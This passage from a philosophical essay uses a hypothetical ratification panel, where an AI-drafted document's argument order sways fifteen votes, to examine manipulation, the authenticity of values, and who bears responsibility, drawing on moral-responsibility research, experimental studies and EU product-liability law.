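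A person can also lose freedom through *domination*, a political idea that Philip Pettit has developed. A slave whose master never interferes with him is still unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy. The panel members may be at the mercy of whoever arranges their document, but if so, this is true in every version of the case, since the developers can always choose the layout without asking anyone. Because domination depends on having this power, it can't explain why a campaigner who uses the power deliberately would take away more autonomy than developers who use it unknowingly.

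### Control that adapts

In *Defeating manipulation arguments*, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias give an account of control that might distinguish the two towns. They start from an *interventionist* theory of causation, on which one factor causes another if changing the first would change the second. Some of these connections hold only in particular circumstances, while others are more robust, meaning that they hold even when many circumstances change. Deery and Nahmias treat the factor with the most robust connection to an action as its causal source.

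In an ordinary deterministic world, the source of an action can be the person's own deliberation. The state of the universe before she was born also led to the action, but that connection is fragile, since many small changes along the way would have led to a different action. A manipulator's intention is connected to the action less fragilely, because the manipulator can adjust to such changes. If Plum had been a kinder man, the neuroscientists would have pressed a different button to get the same murder. Their intention is therefore the source of the murder. Pereboom argues that there is no such difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism.

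We can apply this idea to the panel by imagining equal numbers of two kinds of town. In the first kind, layout A wins 60 votes and layout B wins 45, as in the original case. In the second, people are more impressed by whatever they read last, so B wins 60 and A wins 45. If the developers always use A, perhaps because it scores better on a readability formula, the principle passes in only half of the towns. A campaigner who tests both layouts first will use A in the first kind of town and B in the second, and win 60 votes in every town. Her wish for a yes is more robustly connected to the result than any feature of either layout is.

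But the developers' clarity test would do the same if readers who agree with the principle give higher ratings. In a large enough trial, it would select whichever layout was more persuasive in that town, and the principle would again pass everywhere. So on this account, the important difference is between a layout that would be the same whatever the readers were like and a process that adapts to them, which it can do without anyone intending to influence the vote. But even an adaptive process has limited control over individuals, since 40 members in each town would reject the principle under either layout.

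It is unclear how far the account can be relied on. *Desperately seeking sourcehood* objects that Deery and Nahmias rely on two forms of causal invariance, or robustness, that can conflict, and that any way of resolving the conflict either gives counterintuitive verdicts about who is responsible or undermines their reply to manipulation arguments. In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias argue separately that determinism does not imply that anyone could predict the future perfectly in a world with laws like ours. Diana's plan for Ernie relies on such a prediction, whereas a campaigner only needs to know roughly how many readers each layout will win over.

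### What people say about manipulated agents

Psychologists have tested whether people judge someone differently when a third party intended what she did. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), told 78 participants about a food shortage that leads industrial workers to raid a village and kill innocent people. The government causes the shortage by destroying food stores, either by accident or because it wants the workers to attack. The workers never learn what the government intended. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. The average was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was planned.

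In a second study, with 334 participants, the two versions differed less. The government had the same plan in both, and the workers raided either the village it intended or another one. Blame for the workers averaged 3.89 when they raided the intended village and 4.27 when they raided the other. Blame for the government was nearly the same, at 6.05 and 6.01, so participants were not just moving a fixed amount of blame from one party to the other.

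In their last study, Phillips and Shaw used four different stories and 300 participants. The workers, or their equivalents, again received less blame when a third party had intended the outcome (an average of 4.20, compared with 5.15). Half of the participants also rated whether the third party *made* these people act as they did, and agreement rose from 3.51 to 5.27 when the third party had planned the outcome. The other half rated whether the situation caused the action, and the plan made no significant difference to their answers. People seem to think the third party controls an intended action from a distance, even when they think the circumstances were equally hard to resist.

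Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested which features of manipulation produce this effect. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories. In one story, something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, a businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, and a man called Cedric hits his head and dies. The researchers varied what happened at the top of the skyscraper and combined ratings of the businessman's responsibility, blame, free will and causal role into one score from 1 to 7.

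The businessman and his counterparts in the other stories scored 5.74 when a pigeon dropped a nut and the businessman killed Cedric on purpose, but 3.52 when a tourist deliberately dropped a pill that made the businessman want to kill. The next experiments added the tourist's features one at a time. It made no significant difference whether a person or an animal started the chain, whether that person acted intentionally, or whether he foresaw how the businessman would react. When the person also intended that reaction, the businessman's average score fell from 4.93 to 4.53. His average was 4.87 if both men wanted Cedric dead and 5.44 if only the businessman did. Bypassing the businessman's normal reasoning with the drug had by far the largest separate effect, lowering his score from 5.42 to 3.63. A deliberate killer's average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the stories with bypassing.

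Murray and Lombrozo also found that some of these effects work in reverse. The tourist seemed less responsible when the businessman intended the death too, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. They suggest that when two people both aim at an outcome, the outcome depends less on either one's intentions, so each seems less responsible for it. That explanation resembles Deery and Nahmias's idea of robust control. Bypassing was different, because it lowered the businessman's score much more than the businessman's intention lowered the tourist's.

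These results only partly fit the argument about the two towns. They suggest that intention matters somewhat to ordinary judgements and that damage to a person's reasoning matters much more. But the argument compares the same kind of damage with and without an intention behind it, and the pigeon never drops the pill in Murray and Lombrozo's experiments. An earlier study by Adam Feltz, which they describe, comes closer by comparing a deliberate manipulator with a brain tumour. Participants thought the tumour reduced a person's responsibility significantly less than the manipulator did. This is evidence that many people think it matters whether there is a manipulator, at least when they are deciding whom to hold responsible for a crime.

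Many people also consider a person's history when judging whether she is responsible. In *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*, Taylor and Maranges (2020) report three experiments in which a substantial number of participants did not hold a person responsible if her past included manipulation. In one experiment, 58 per cent denied that a woman called Sally was responsible when her story included manipulation, compared with 2.9 per cent when it did not.

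Participants in all these studies judged responsibility, usually for a killing, and people may use different standards when they judge whether a voter governed herself. A participant who blames the workers less because the government tricked them may simply feel sorry for them or be angry with the government. Neither reaction implies that the workers reasoned worse in one version than in the other. In the study closest to the known version, the tourist foresaw the businessman's reaction without intending it, and this foresight made no significant difference to how people judged the businessman. If people judge voters the same way, they would probably see the fifteen as equally autonomous whether or not the developers knew about the gap.

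## Whether the endorsement is the person's own

A voter can be capable of governing herself and still hold a view that is not really her own. Many theories of autonomy have two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) calls competency conditions and authenticity conditions. Competency covers abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity concerns whether a person's values are her own. The fifteen seem competent, but it is still an open question whether the concern for future people that moved them to vote yes is their own.

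Some patients with anorexia refuse food even at the risk of death. According to *The ability to value*, such patients often pass clinical assessments of decision-making capacity. Some ethicists still regard the value these patients place on thinness as pathological, because it comes from the illness and not from the person. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* mentions, as some support for this view, that the value tends to vanish when the illness abates. But clinicians should not decide which values are correct, and if an illness lasts long enough to change someone's identity, it becomes hard to say which values are the patient's.

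A man with dementia may no longer be able to follow an argument or manage his money, yet still insist on giving to the lifeboat charity he has supported for fifty years. The value is his own, even though he is not competent to decide how much he can afford to give.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, draws a related distinction between *sovereignty* and *non-alienation*. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation if her own values or deep commitments determine it. A policy that fits a citizen's principles may infringe her sovereignty if the state enforces it without her consent. As an example of sovereignty without non-alienation, Enoch tentatively suggests a woman deeply committed to sexual modesty who, in a weak moment, initiates sex with a man she is having a drink with. She has the last word, but what happens does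 not reflect her commitments. All 100 panel members have the last word on their own votes, but it is unclear whether the votes of the fifteen reflect their commitments.

### Whether she would endorse it under other arrangements

An endorsement looks more like a person's own if she would have given it under any reasonable arrangement of the same arguments. If nobody moves in the opposite direction, 45 panel members accept the principle under both layouts and 40 reject it under both, so 85 pass this test and 15 fail. Adding a third layout could only reduce the number who pass. Someone would also have to decide which layouts are reasonable, which raises the problem of the neutral baseline again.

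Values that people owe to their upbringing are a counterexample. Suppose a woman from a Quaker family is a committed pacifist, but would have joined the army if the neighbours had adopted her as a baby. Her pacifism depends on an accident, but it would be strange to say that it isn't hers.

One could reply that a different childhood changes more than how the arguments are arranged. The pacifist has also lived by her pacifism for decades, made sacrifices for it and defended it against objections, while a panel member's view may be an hour old. But if time can make a value someone's own, then a panel member who lives by the principle for thirty years will make it her own too, even if she would have rejected it had the arguments been arranged differently. The test is therefore more useful for recent endorsements than for long-held ones.

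Passing the test is not enough to show that the endorsement is the person's own either. A cult that isolates its recruits and deprives them of sleep may win them over whatever order it presents its doctrines in.

### Whether she still accepts it after learning how it came about

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her feelings came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice, she would reject them. This suggests that a view is a person's own if they would keep it after learning where it came from.

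A panel member who accepted the principle under layout A could learn about the 15-point gap. Of the 60 people who accepted it, 15 would have rejected it under layout B, so unless she knows that her view is unusually firm or unusually shaky, she should put the chance that the order decided her vote at one in four. She might still find the arguments convincing, or she might want to think again. The developers could tell her about the gap in the known version, but nobody knows about it in the other two, so her not objecting there is no evidence that she would stand by her vote if she knew.

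People may also keep a view because the influence is still affecting them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a banner that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot compared with no banner, but neither detectably changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. The results leave room for a small effect. The panel might also respond better to a measured gap, which is more informative than a warning about a general tendency.

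A person can know about an influence without knowing whether it affected her. Scientific American reports that in the experiments with biased writing assistants, attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Having written every word herself, such a participant could easily have concluded that the bias had not affected her.

The most serious problem arises when the process itself produces the person's acceptance of it. A cult member may know exactly how the cult recruited her and be grateful for it. Her approval, like the higher-order desires in Frankfurt's theory, may come from manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that testing that approval by further reflection leads to a regress.

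In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in practice when they used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements, and actions that did not fit the user's values. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user had actually made an inauthentic value judgement, but they stress that such cases may leave no trace in a conversation. Regret is one of the main signs available, and someone whose values had really changed might not feel any.

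### Whether it fits her earlier commitments

One way to judge whether an endorsement is a person's own is to compare it with commitments she held before reading the document. One panel member may have believed all her life that a person's suffering matters equally wherever he lives. The principle extends that belief from distance to time, so accepting it fits what she already believed, even if a different layout would have led her to reject it. Another member has always put his family and his town first. If he accepts the principle after twenty minutes of reading, we have more reason to wonder where his new view came from.

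But a real conversion would also fail this test. A man who has hunted since childhood, and whose friends all hunt, looks closely at a dying deer and never hunts again. His new conviction conflicts with nearly everything he valued the day before, yet it may be more fully his own than the habits he inherited. We could say that it fits a deeper concern for animals that he already had, but if we look hard enough we can find a deeper concern to fit almost any change, and then the test excludes very little.

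A view can also fit a person's earlier commitments because something distorted those too. People form *adaptive preferences* in response to limited options, like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Enoch argues that these preferences lack autonomy when injustice has shaped them. A woman who has learned since girlhood to want little for herself may consent to an unjust marriage, and her consent will fit her other beliefs.

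### Persuasion and mind-hacking

We could compare a person's endorsement with what an ideal version of her would think, rather than with her past views. Carlsmith discusses *idealizing subjectivism*, the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealising process, such as acquiring all the relevant information. This was something like his best guess, but he has come to doubt that it can supply an authoritative standard. One difficulty is that the process has to allow legitimate persuasion while excluding brainwashing and what he calls "mind-hacking".

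He considers asking whether a method of persuasion would have worked no matter what it was used to argue. If a fiery orator could convince an audience of anything, their agreement with any particular claim is suspect. The order effect in the panel case looks bad by this standard, since whichever side comes first gains votes. The document as a whole looks better, because no layout would persuade 60 members that only people born on a Tuesday matter.

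Carlsmith thinks this test is not enough. People grow attached to the town they happen to grow up in, and hardly anyone considers that mind-hacking. Some forms of mind-hacking might also work only because of their content. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She may now regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would believe it had shown her a more compelling way to live.

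If an arithmetic book left her believing that two plus two is five, we could say that it had misled her. Idealizing subjectivists think the only truth about what she should value is what her ideal self would value, so before they could say that the novel had misled her about values, they would have to decide whether her ideal self has read it.

Carlsmith examines three ways to identify the right process:

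1. We could look for a process that is best whatever the person's attitudes are, and full information is the most promising candidate. But she might end up with different values depending on which books she read first. Facts alone also don't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake.
2. We could use the process she favours now. She may be torn between several, however, and this option leaves no room for her to be mistaken about which process to trust.
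3. We could use the process she would favour if she were already ideal, which is circular. Requiring only that a process lead her to approve of it is too weak, because someone who could brainwash her into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her describe this as seeing the light.

More safeguards do not obviously help. If ten copies of a person spent a thousand years checking each step of her reasoning, she could still ask why there were not a hundred copies. Carlsmith allows that many different processes might lead to at least partly similar values. For example, he thinks few versions of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Such agreement would rule out some values without settling every question.

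### If people partly create their values

Carlsmith concludes that people have to partly create their values, instead of discovering what some ideal self has already decided. He compares the possible versions of himself to advisers. Knowing what each would recommend is useful, but none has the authority to decide for him. Even if every reasonable process would turn him into a villain, he could treat that as one more fact and choose how to respond to it.

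On this view, a panel member with no settled opinion about future people has no real answer waiting to be found, so layout A doesn't hide one if it leads her to accept the principle. This makes it harder to show that the layout distorted her view, but it also gives the layout more influence, because it affects who she becomes as well as how well she understands herself. An AI system that chooses which options she sees, and in what order, therefore helps create her values, even if it doesn't aim to. If she can decide for herself how much weight to give what she would have thought under layout B, the developers in the known version have denied her that chance by not telling her about the gap.

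A moral realist would object to this whole account, because realists believe that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If they are right, the welfare of people a century from now either counts equally or does not, and a layout that moves readers away from the truth misleads them. The egoist novel is then easy to classify if egoism is false. But a realist still needs a way to tell which layout brings people closer to the truth, and the panel has no known correct answers to check against.

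Moral realism also doesn't settle whether an endorsement is the person's own. A cult could brainwash someone into a true moral belief. Enoch is a realist, and he sees no conflict between believing that people are subject to moral laws they did not make and believing that it is valuable for a person to be the author of her own life. A realist can therefore say that one of the fifteen has reached the right answer and still doubt that the answer is her own.

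### Value change that a person directs

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She treats legitimacy as a property of the process of change. It is hard to say whether a change of values is good in itself, because the person judges it by different values before and after.

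Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz, but a recommendation system keeps offering them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's does not. Ammann attributes the difference to how much each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. She thinks Finley's case has elements of both.

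The panel members are somewhere between Daniel and Finley. They knew they were reading a document meant to inform a decision about values, and they could stop, reread or argue back. But they could not correct for the order of the arguments, because they didn't know how it was affecting them. This limit on their control is the same in all three versions, although the known version is the only one in which the developers could have removed it simply by telling them.

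One objection is that people sometimes have good reason to commit to a change they cannot interrupt, like someone crossing a rope bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann sees the appeal of this and accepts that her standard would sometimes rule out changes that would have been good. She still keeps the standard because she thinks the risks of abandoning legitimacy are much worse.

Ammann also warns that it is wrong to prevent legitimate change. She draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, and so should protect their ability to change their minds. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from exploring new values would restrict their freedom even if it never gave anyone a false belief. People's values can also be restricted without anyone intending it. Ammann borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the idea of *value collapse*,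 in which an explicit measure of something people value narrows their attention until they stop noticing what the measure leaves out. Students who concentrate on their grades may lose sight of curiosity or wisdom. Similarly, an AI assistant that suggests hobbies to match a man's existing tastes may keep him from discovering a new one.

This is a serious problem for anyone who would protect authenticity by keeping people close to their earlier commitments. Suppose 50 panel members would have accepted the principle before reading anything, namely the 45 who accept it under either layout and five of the fifteen. If an AI system gave each member the layout less likely to change her mind, those five would read layout A, the other ten would read layout B, and the total would stay at 50. Every vote would fit the voter's earlier commitments, but the system would have kept some members from changing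 their minds through their own reasoning and being glad they had.

### When her values leave the question open

Philosophers began to appeal to ideal selves mainly to deal with mistakes. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink what he believes is gin, but the glass contains petrol. He would not want it if he knew, so his desire gives him no reason to drink it.

Information can rule out the petrol but still not determine which of several good lives a person should choose. Consider a woman who cares about her health, her friends, interesting work and above all the environment. With full information and consistent values, she might become a conservationist on a remote island, a climate scientist in New York or an investor in green technology in Brussels. Each would be an ideal version of her, and they would disagree about what she should do now. Some of these versions might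 be violent eco-terrorists, who would despise the conservationist for her comfortable life.

It is not clear that the best ideal self is the one closest to who the person already is. People idealise because their present desires may contain mistakes, so staying close to those desires may not make an ideal self better. Several ideal selves may also be equally close.

Another solution is to let the ideal selves vote. If six of a panel member's ten ideal selves accepted the principle and four rejected it, she should accept it. Layout B would then lead her to the wrong answer by her own standards. But nobody can carry out such a vote, and she might not care about the result, particularly if the six had six incompatible reasons for agreeing.

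A more appealing solution is modelled on trusteeship. The actual person would look at all her ideal selves and choose one to act on her behalf, and she should do whatever that self would want her to do. All of them are fully informed and consistent, so she can't choose irrationally, and the choice is her own. People sometimes make a similar choice when they turn down a job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

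In the panel case, a layout can settle a question that a member's values left open. This does not distort her values, because they did not favor either answer. But under the trusteeship solution she should know the alternatives when she chooses, and a member who reads only layout A doesn't know that she could have found the opposite view just as natural. So although her yes is compatible with her values, she has not chosen between the people she might become.

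The fifteen need not all be in this position. Suppose five have values that support the principle, three have values that count against it, and seven have values that leave it open. Layout A then leads three members away from their own values, while layout B leads five away. Neither layout distorts the values of the seven. We can't see this division from the votes alone, which is one reason a 15-point gap is compatible with very different amounts of distortion.

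Even if the question were open for all fifteen, the layout would push them all the same way. The everyday accidents that settle open questions, such as a member's mood or breakfast, would push some towards yes and others towards no. If each of the fifteen decided as if by tossing a coin, and the other 85 votes stayed the same, the principle would pass about 85 times in 100, whereas it always passes under layout A and never under layout B.

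## Who is responsible and what care requires

The developers chose Layout A, which pushes all fifteen members the same way. That makes them a cause of the result, but people often cause things they shouldn't be blamed for. Since every document has an order, the fairest criticism is that the developers let a ratification depend on the order they chose, and treated 60 votes as the panel's approval when another reasonable layout would have produced 45.

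### What makes someone blameworthy

People usually excuse someone who had no control over what happened or who could not have known about it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), holds that a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action and can freely choose between alternatives based on them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, adds that he must have intended what he did. If someone bumps into a man holding a cup of coffee and it spills on an expensive carpet, the man isn't responsible for the damage, but he would be if he had tipped the cup on purpose.

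Requiring an aim for all blame is too strict, because some faults lie between deliberate wrongs and accidents. The man is *reckless* if he dances with a full cup, knowing that he may well spill it and having no good reason to take the risk. He is *negligent* if he leaves the cup on the arm of a sofa without thinking, when any reasonable guest would have seen that it might fall. If he holds the cup carefully and the handle comes off, he is not to blame, though he should probably still help clean the carpet.

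### Verdicts on the developers

The developers had control in all three versions, since they had both layouts and could have used either or both, but their knowledge differed between versions. None of them intended to influence the vote, unlike a campaigner who picks layout A to win it.

In the known version, they were at least reckless, because they knew that A would add about fifteen votes in every hundred and that this could be enough to pass the principle. A's clarity was a reason to keep it, but it didn't justify failing to disclose the gap.

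In the unchecked version, they didn't know about the gap, but they should have looked for one. Evidence that order affects judgement had been public for years, and a ratification matters more than a minor office decision. Looking would have taken little extra work, because they were already asking test readers how clear each layout was and could have asked the same readers whether they accepted the principle. So they were negligent. A volunteer group with no test readers and no budget would have a better excuse.

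In the version where the test missed the gap, they made a blameless error, provided the test was good enough for the decision that depended on it. With 400 readers for each layout instead of 200, the chance of missing the gap would fall from about one in seven to about one in a hundred. Whether reasonable care required the larger trial depends on how much it would have cost and how hard the principle would be to repeal.

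It also depends on how the developers interpreted the result. Suppose the smaller trial had found a gap of 8 points, with a margin of error of about 10. The result would not be statistically significant, and the true gap could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of B to 18 in favour of A. If the developers then announced that order made no difference, they would be careless even though they had run a competent test. To narrow the margin to 5 points, they would need about 770 readers for each layout.

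### The organisation, the AI system and the voters

So far the developers have acted as one person, but a real organisation might divide the work. Suppose an analyst finds the gap and reports it in an appendix. An editor who hasn't seen the appendix picks the clearer layout, and a director approves the vote after reading a one-page summary. Nobody both knew about the gap and chose the layout, so each of them has some excuse. Political theorists call this the *problem of many hands*.

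One answer is to blame the organisation itself. Courtenage draws on philosophers such as Peter French, who argue that a company can be a moral agent if its roles and procedures let it compare options, evaluate the harm each would do, and act on the result. The organisation in the example was at fault because its procedure kept the knowledge in its files from the director, who had control. The director is also at fault if designing that procedure was her job.

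The company that trained the AI system may be a different organisation from the developers who used it for a ratification. Matthias describes how an operating manual moves responsibility from a manufacturer to an operator. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator can predict and control it, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If the company knew that its system tended to put supporting arguments first, and that this won readers over, it should have warned its customers. A warning would shift most of the responsibility to the developers. They would bear some responsibility even without a warning, because they could test the finished document themselves.

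Blaming the AI system is harder to justify. Courtenage thinks that machines generally fail the control condition, because their designers determined the beliefs and desires they act on. In his view, this puts a machine in the position of a covertly manipulated person, like Professor Plum after the neuroscientists programmed him. Organisations also have designers, but they choose through their human members, so Courtenage does not excuse them. He allows that a machine could be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it sufficient freedom. One could object that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing either. Courtenage would then need to explain why a designer's influence excuses a machine when a parent's influence does not excuse a grown child.

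We can leave that dispute open here. The system did not choose between the layouts, so it had no control over which one the panel read. Current language models can explain what an order effect is, but this one had no information about how the panel would vote. Blaming it might also distract from the people who made the choice. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that systems that seem to have judgement encourage people to treat them as collaborators and defer to them, which can obscure who is responsible. An editor who says "the AI put it in that order" has described how the draft came about, but she still decided to use it.

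The panel members controlled their own votes, and it is fair to ask each of them to explain hers. But they did not know how the order affected them and had no practical way to find out. Telling them to read more carefully would be a poor remedy, since warnings did not protect users of biased writing assistants. It would also put the burden on the wrong people. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, Klenk (2023) raises this worry about theories that define manipulation as hidden influence. If awareness is enough to undo manipulation, people may focus on educating victims when they should be disciplining manipulators.

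### When nobody is to blame

Matthias argues that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from an office tower's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed every error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. He also thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines, so there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

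He considers the reply that manufacturers can predict their machines' behaviour statistically, and answers that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, a particular lift may still make a mistake. That may be right about the executive, whose complaint concerns one lift on one day. But it doesn't help the developers in the known version. The complaint against them concerns the total number of members swayed, so the knowledge they needed was statistical. They knew roughly how many members the layout would sway, though not which ones.

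The panel's document also doesn't learn. It stays the same from the test to the vote, so the developers can examine it for as long as they like. Matthias's argument would apply better to a system that composed a new layout for every member and changed its behavior after each conversation. Nobody could test those layouts beforehand because they wouldn't exist yet, but the developers could still choose not to use such a system for a ratification.

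Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias identified only one of four problems:

- In a *culpability gap*, something has gone wrong but nobody deserves blame. This is the missed version.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their own decisions to others. The developers may be unable to say why the system produced these two layouts, or why one persuades more readers.
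- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that make decisions about them. This could happen if a ministry adopted the principle and referred all questions about the vote to a private contractor, which then refused to publish its tests.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. In the unchecked version, nobody thought that checking for bias was part of the job.

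The known version has no culpability gap, though the organisation could still leave the public without an explanation. The unchecked version also has no culpability gap if the developers were negligent, but their negligence came from a gap in active responsibility. Better training or a clear assignment of duties might have prevented it.

### Replies to the responsibility gap

Some apparent responsibility gaps disappear when we consider an earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. He could not have foreseen what it would do, but he knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway. Developers who let an untested system arrange a ratification document may similarly be responsible for taking that risk. This reply relies on a duty of foresight. The developers in the missed version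 fulfilled that duty, so they can't be culpable on this basis.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some culpability gaps will remain. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this as long as the risk is low and fairly distributed. Simpson and Müller would require builders of AI systems to keep the failure rate as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, and they don't want engineers to settle it alone. Courts used to rely heavily on doctors' opinions when deciding whether another doctor had been negligent, but have moved away from this because a profession's standards can reflect its own interests. By the same reasoning, developers shouldn't decide alone how large a gap is acceptable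 in a ratification. Someone who opposes the principle might object to a gap of 5 points that a developer finds negligible.

Another reply is to divide responsibility among many contributors. People whose essays put the case for future people first, raters who preferred agreeable answers and engineers who chose the training data may each have contributed a little to layout A. But a rater who once preferred a friendly answer has hardly wronged the panel, and thousands of such contributions together don't make anyone culpable. Dividing blame makes more sense within the organisation, where the analyst, the editor and the director could each have prevented the problem by talking to the others.

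Finally, the law can make someone pay without finding anyone at fault. This can compensate victims when no one was careless, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it covers only harms that claimants can prove, and that a rich company may pay and carry on as before. It is also hard to see what sum would compensate a panel for a vote that might have gone the other way, whereas a court can put a price on a missed business meeting.

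### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is an example of liability without fault. A claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats the providers of those systems as manufacturers. According to the European Parliament, it will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

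It doesn't treat information as a product. An e-book, for example, falls outside the rules, and the panel's document probably does too. A panel member would have to argue that the AI system itself was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Even if she succeeded, she would also need to have suffered one of three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health; damage to property; or the destruction or corruption of data that she doesn't use professionally. A distorted endorsement is none of these. If the principle later raises her taxes, she suffers pure economic loss, which does not by itself trigger liability under the Directive. Neither do privacy infringements or discrimination. So the Directive gives the fifteen no claim in any version of the case.

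It might apply if similar influence led to physical harm. Suppose an AI medical assistant presents true arguments about an operation in an order that leads a patient to refuse it, and she dies. Death is one of the listed harms, but the company could reply that the text she read was information and that nothing was wrong with the software. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish information from software when a program's main function is to produce text.

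Such a case would also show how this kind of liability differs from blame. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Developers who missed an order effect because their trial was too small could not use this defence if a larger trial would have found it, so they might have to pay for an error that was not their fault.

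Other claims depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). National preparations for the product rules have been uneven. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not yet published a draft of its law, according to *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the Irish law firm Matheson. The United Kingdom is considering a similar change. In October 2026, its Law Commission proposed treating software and AI systems as products, with a consultation open until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

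### Responsibility that looks forward

The philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for a culprit is sometimes the wrong approach. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) is the clothing industry. Workers in many factories endure long hours, dangerous buildings and illegally low wages. Some of their managers are guilty of crimes, and Young wants courts to punish them. But a factory owner may be close to bankruptcy and pressed by an exporter, who is pressed by a famous brand whose customers want cheap clothes. Punishing one owner changes little, because other factories will open under the same pressures.

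Young calls this *structural injustice*. It exists when the combined actions of many people and institutions put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or plenty. Most of those involved are following accepted rules and pursuing ordinary goals. On her *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to the process shares a responsibility to work with others to change it, even if they are guilty of nothing and nobody can trace a particular harm to any one person's actions.

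One vote by 100 people is not a structural injustice in this sense, but it would be closer to one if most public consultations used documents from a few AI systems that always put tenants' objections on the last page. Tenants might then lose one decision after another without anyone treating them unfairly on purpose. The companies that make the systems, the public bodies that buy them and the officials who rely on the documents would all be contributing.

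Young's model also lets us criticise what is normal. Blame usually assumes that the wrongdoer departed from a normal and acceptable state of affairs, but there is no neutral order from which layout A departs. Under Young's model, we can say that public bodies should stop basing close decisions on a single layout, and we need not first decide which layout is biased.

Talk of shared responsibility risks letting guilty people off lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model leads us to play down the culpability of the American people, as a political collective, for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. The developers in the known version might likewise say that the whole industry needs to improve how AI systems arrange arguments. That may be true, but they had the figures for their own document. Young would not accept the excuse, because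 she wanted her model to supplement ordinary blame, not replace it.

### Repair without blame

A duty to put something right doesn't always depend on fault. If an exam board discovers that a printer dropped a page from some candidates' papers, it has to reconsider their marks even if its own staff did everything properly. The candidates can object that their marks don't measure what they should, whether or not anyone is to blame.

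Suppose that a year after the vote in the missed version, a researcher repeats the trial with more readers and finds the 15-point gap. The developers were blameless when the panel voted, but they now know what their counterparts in the known version knew. They would be at fault for staying silent. They should tell the panel, and the organisation should reopen the ratification, because it ran the first vote and is in the best position to run another.

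Reopening the ratification means holding a new vote, not replacing 60 with 45. But if the principle would pass under either layout, publishing the figures would be enough. Reopening may also harm people who relied on the first result. It would be unreasonable to ask a town that has built flood defences because of the principle to demolish them, but a new vote could still decide whether the principle applies to the town's next budget.

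The duty is stronger in the known version, where the developers also owe the panel an apology and should probably pay for the second vote themselves.

### Random order and the two-layout rule

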